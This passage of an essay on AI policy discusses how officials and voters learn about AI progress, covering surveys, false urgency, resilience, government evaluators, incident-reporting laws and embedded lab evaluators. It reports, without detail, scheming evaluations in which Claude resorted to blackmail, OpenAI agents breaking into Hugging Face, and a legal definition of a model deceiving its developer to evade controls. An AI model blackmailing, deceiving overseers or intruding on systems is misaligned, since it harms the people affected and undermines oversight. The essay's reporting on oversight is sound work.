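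The wording probably increased support. The option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative made users responsible for anything illegal. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. But across eight wordings, support for federal oversight never fell below 59%.

If a large majority wants rules and legislators don't pass them, the obstacle may be that few people vote on the issue, or that companies have more influence than voters. Telling the public about time horizons would solve neither problem unless it made people care more, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect that it would.

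However, support for "standards" in general doesn't settle which standards to adopt. In the same survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory standards. The choice between those policies depends partly on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and whether auditors could keep up with them. Voters can leave that judgment to legislators without following AI progress themselves, but the legislators then need to know how fast AI is advancing and in what direction.

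### False urgency

Overestimating the pace of AI can also lead to bad policy. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published on the legal website Lawfare in response to Aschenbrenner's essay, argues that leaders who think a decisive race will end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it, including nationalizing laboratories, limiting the work of foreign researchers and banning large models. It compares this to the Cold War, when fear of communism ruined lives in the United States and the domino theory helped lead the country into Vietnam. If AGI is ten years further away than Aschenbrenner thought, desperate measures would waste a decade that researchers could use to make AI safer and governments could use to build trust.

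Kannegieter's technical case now looks weak. He wrote that language models could not reason, and cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43%, compared with 84% for the average person. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of that test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. But his policy argument doesn't depend on those claims. Even if AI were improving faster than he expected, a government could still make a terrible decision because it believed that a rival would have superintelligence next year.

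Officials may also mistake the companies' timelines for a scientific consensus. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio adds that people who doubt AGI is possible or desirable seldom choose careers building it, so AI laboratory staff are a self-selected group of believers.

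But the survey question was about whether a particular method would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Someone could think that larger versions of early 2025 models would never become AGI and still expect researchers to find the missing ideas by 2030. The figure therefore supports Salvaggio's warning against assuming that experts agree, but it supports the claim in his title less strongly.

Talk of distant catastrophe does not seem to distract the public from present harms, despite common complaints that it does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Messages about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A legislature could still neglect one danger while attending to the other, because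 it has limited time for hearings and bills.

The danger of false urgency is a reason to inform officials more accurately, not to leave them uninformed.

### Preparing whatever the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that good policy shouldn't depend on who is right about AI's future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that experts will not agree on the risks, and that estimates of the chance of catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events or precise models to calculate it from. They also argue that compromise often won't work. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which they consider the greater danger if AI develops like earlier technologies.

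They recommend resilience, meaning steps taken in advance that reduce the damage when something goes wrong. A hospital that repairs its software, keeps backups and practices working without computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and think that the first three would help whatever happens:

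- protecting democratic institutions such as a free press
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules, technical staff in government and public AI literacy
- direct safeguards such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- making AI more widely available and more competitive, which helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control

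Several of these measures would reduce awareness gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to know much more about how people use AI and how it fails. They put little weight on forecasts, but they advise governments to pursue the last group of measures cautiously and be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, so governments would still need to monitor that trajectory.

The trajectory also affects how quickly governments need to build resilience. In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the strongest ones, so restricting access to a dangerous model gains little time. If they are right, hospitals and power companies have only those months to repair their systems after a new hacking ability appears. An official who expects such abilities in the 2030s could reasonably spread the repairs over ten years, while one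 who expects them next spring would pay for the repairs now.

Some people who reject the view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* agree with much of its policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles past technologies. Yet it says the policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes strong defenses even more important. This supports the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that resilience appeals to people with different forecasts.

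However, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. They blame the difficulty of coordinating many agencies and passing laws. If that is the main obstacle, better-informed officials would still struggle to get much done.

### Government evaluators

Different remedies for awareness gaps inform different groups. A government evaluator such as Britain's AI Security Institute mainly informs officials, who no longer have to rely on what companies tell them.

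A government evaluator can also correct exaggeration. In July 2025, the institute criticized research on whether AI models scheme against their developers. It found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* One well-known such experiment, in which Claude resorted to blackmail, had already come up in Congress. News reports seldom explained that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. A legislator who read only the headline knew of a real result but probably misunderstood it.

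David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the institute's report to argue that such tests were designed "to grab headlines." The researchers replied that extreme tests help identify real dangers. Sacks's citation is evidence that officials use a government evaluator's findings, but not that they come away with a balanced view.

### Disclosure and incident-reporting laws

Incident-reporting laws are meant to inform governments about events that companies might prefer not to disclose. The Institute for Law & AI argues that real incidents can also help settle disagreements about AI that theory can't resolve.

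California's reporting law did not help the state learn about one of the year's most important AI incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the breach itself on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part days later, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

Illinois's law might not have worked any better. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably have to qualify under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered any of the existing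 state laws.

European rules have gaps as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the act in light of its purpose. But the act lets European regulators share reports with their American counterparts, so reports made under a stricter European rule could also inform officials elsewhere.

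Even when a company reports, the public may learn little. California restricts reports on companies' internal use of their models to staff who need to see them. Illinois will receive confidential risk summaries roughly every three months but publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. These limits protect secrets that could help hackers, but they leave voters and most legislators dependent on a few officials for information.

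Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether anyone enforces the rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would get nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals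 were justified.

This kind of access informs the evaluators first. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Officials and the public learn only what the evaluators publish.

METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic offers some evidence that inside access can give the public new information. It revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured, though the company's redactions kept other groups from fully checking the result.

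Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent researchers to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a leading laboratory, and that banks get whole teams of examiners. A more important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

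Other evaluators may be less independent. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalizing contracts with outside assessors. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are,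 evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Public education

Only education and public debate would directly close the gap among voters. California has begun a public deliberation program called Engaged California. Harvard's summary page for Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* describes it as the first run by an American state. A new law is intended to make it permanent. Such a program could give ordinary people time to hear and question opposing experts, which a poll can't do. Without a comparison group, though, nobody could tell how much the sessions had taught participants about AI.

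A course that taught only what the best current model can do would soon be out of date. Teachers could give students knowledge that stays useful longer by explaining how researchers measure AI progress, where to find the latest figures, and why specialists who know those figures still disagree about what comes next.
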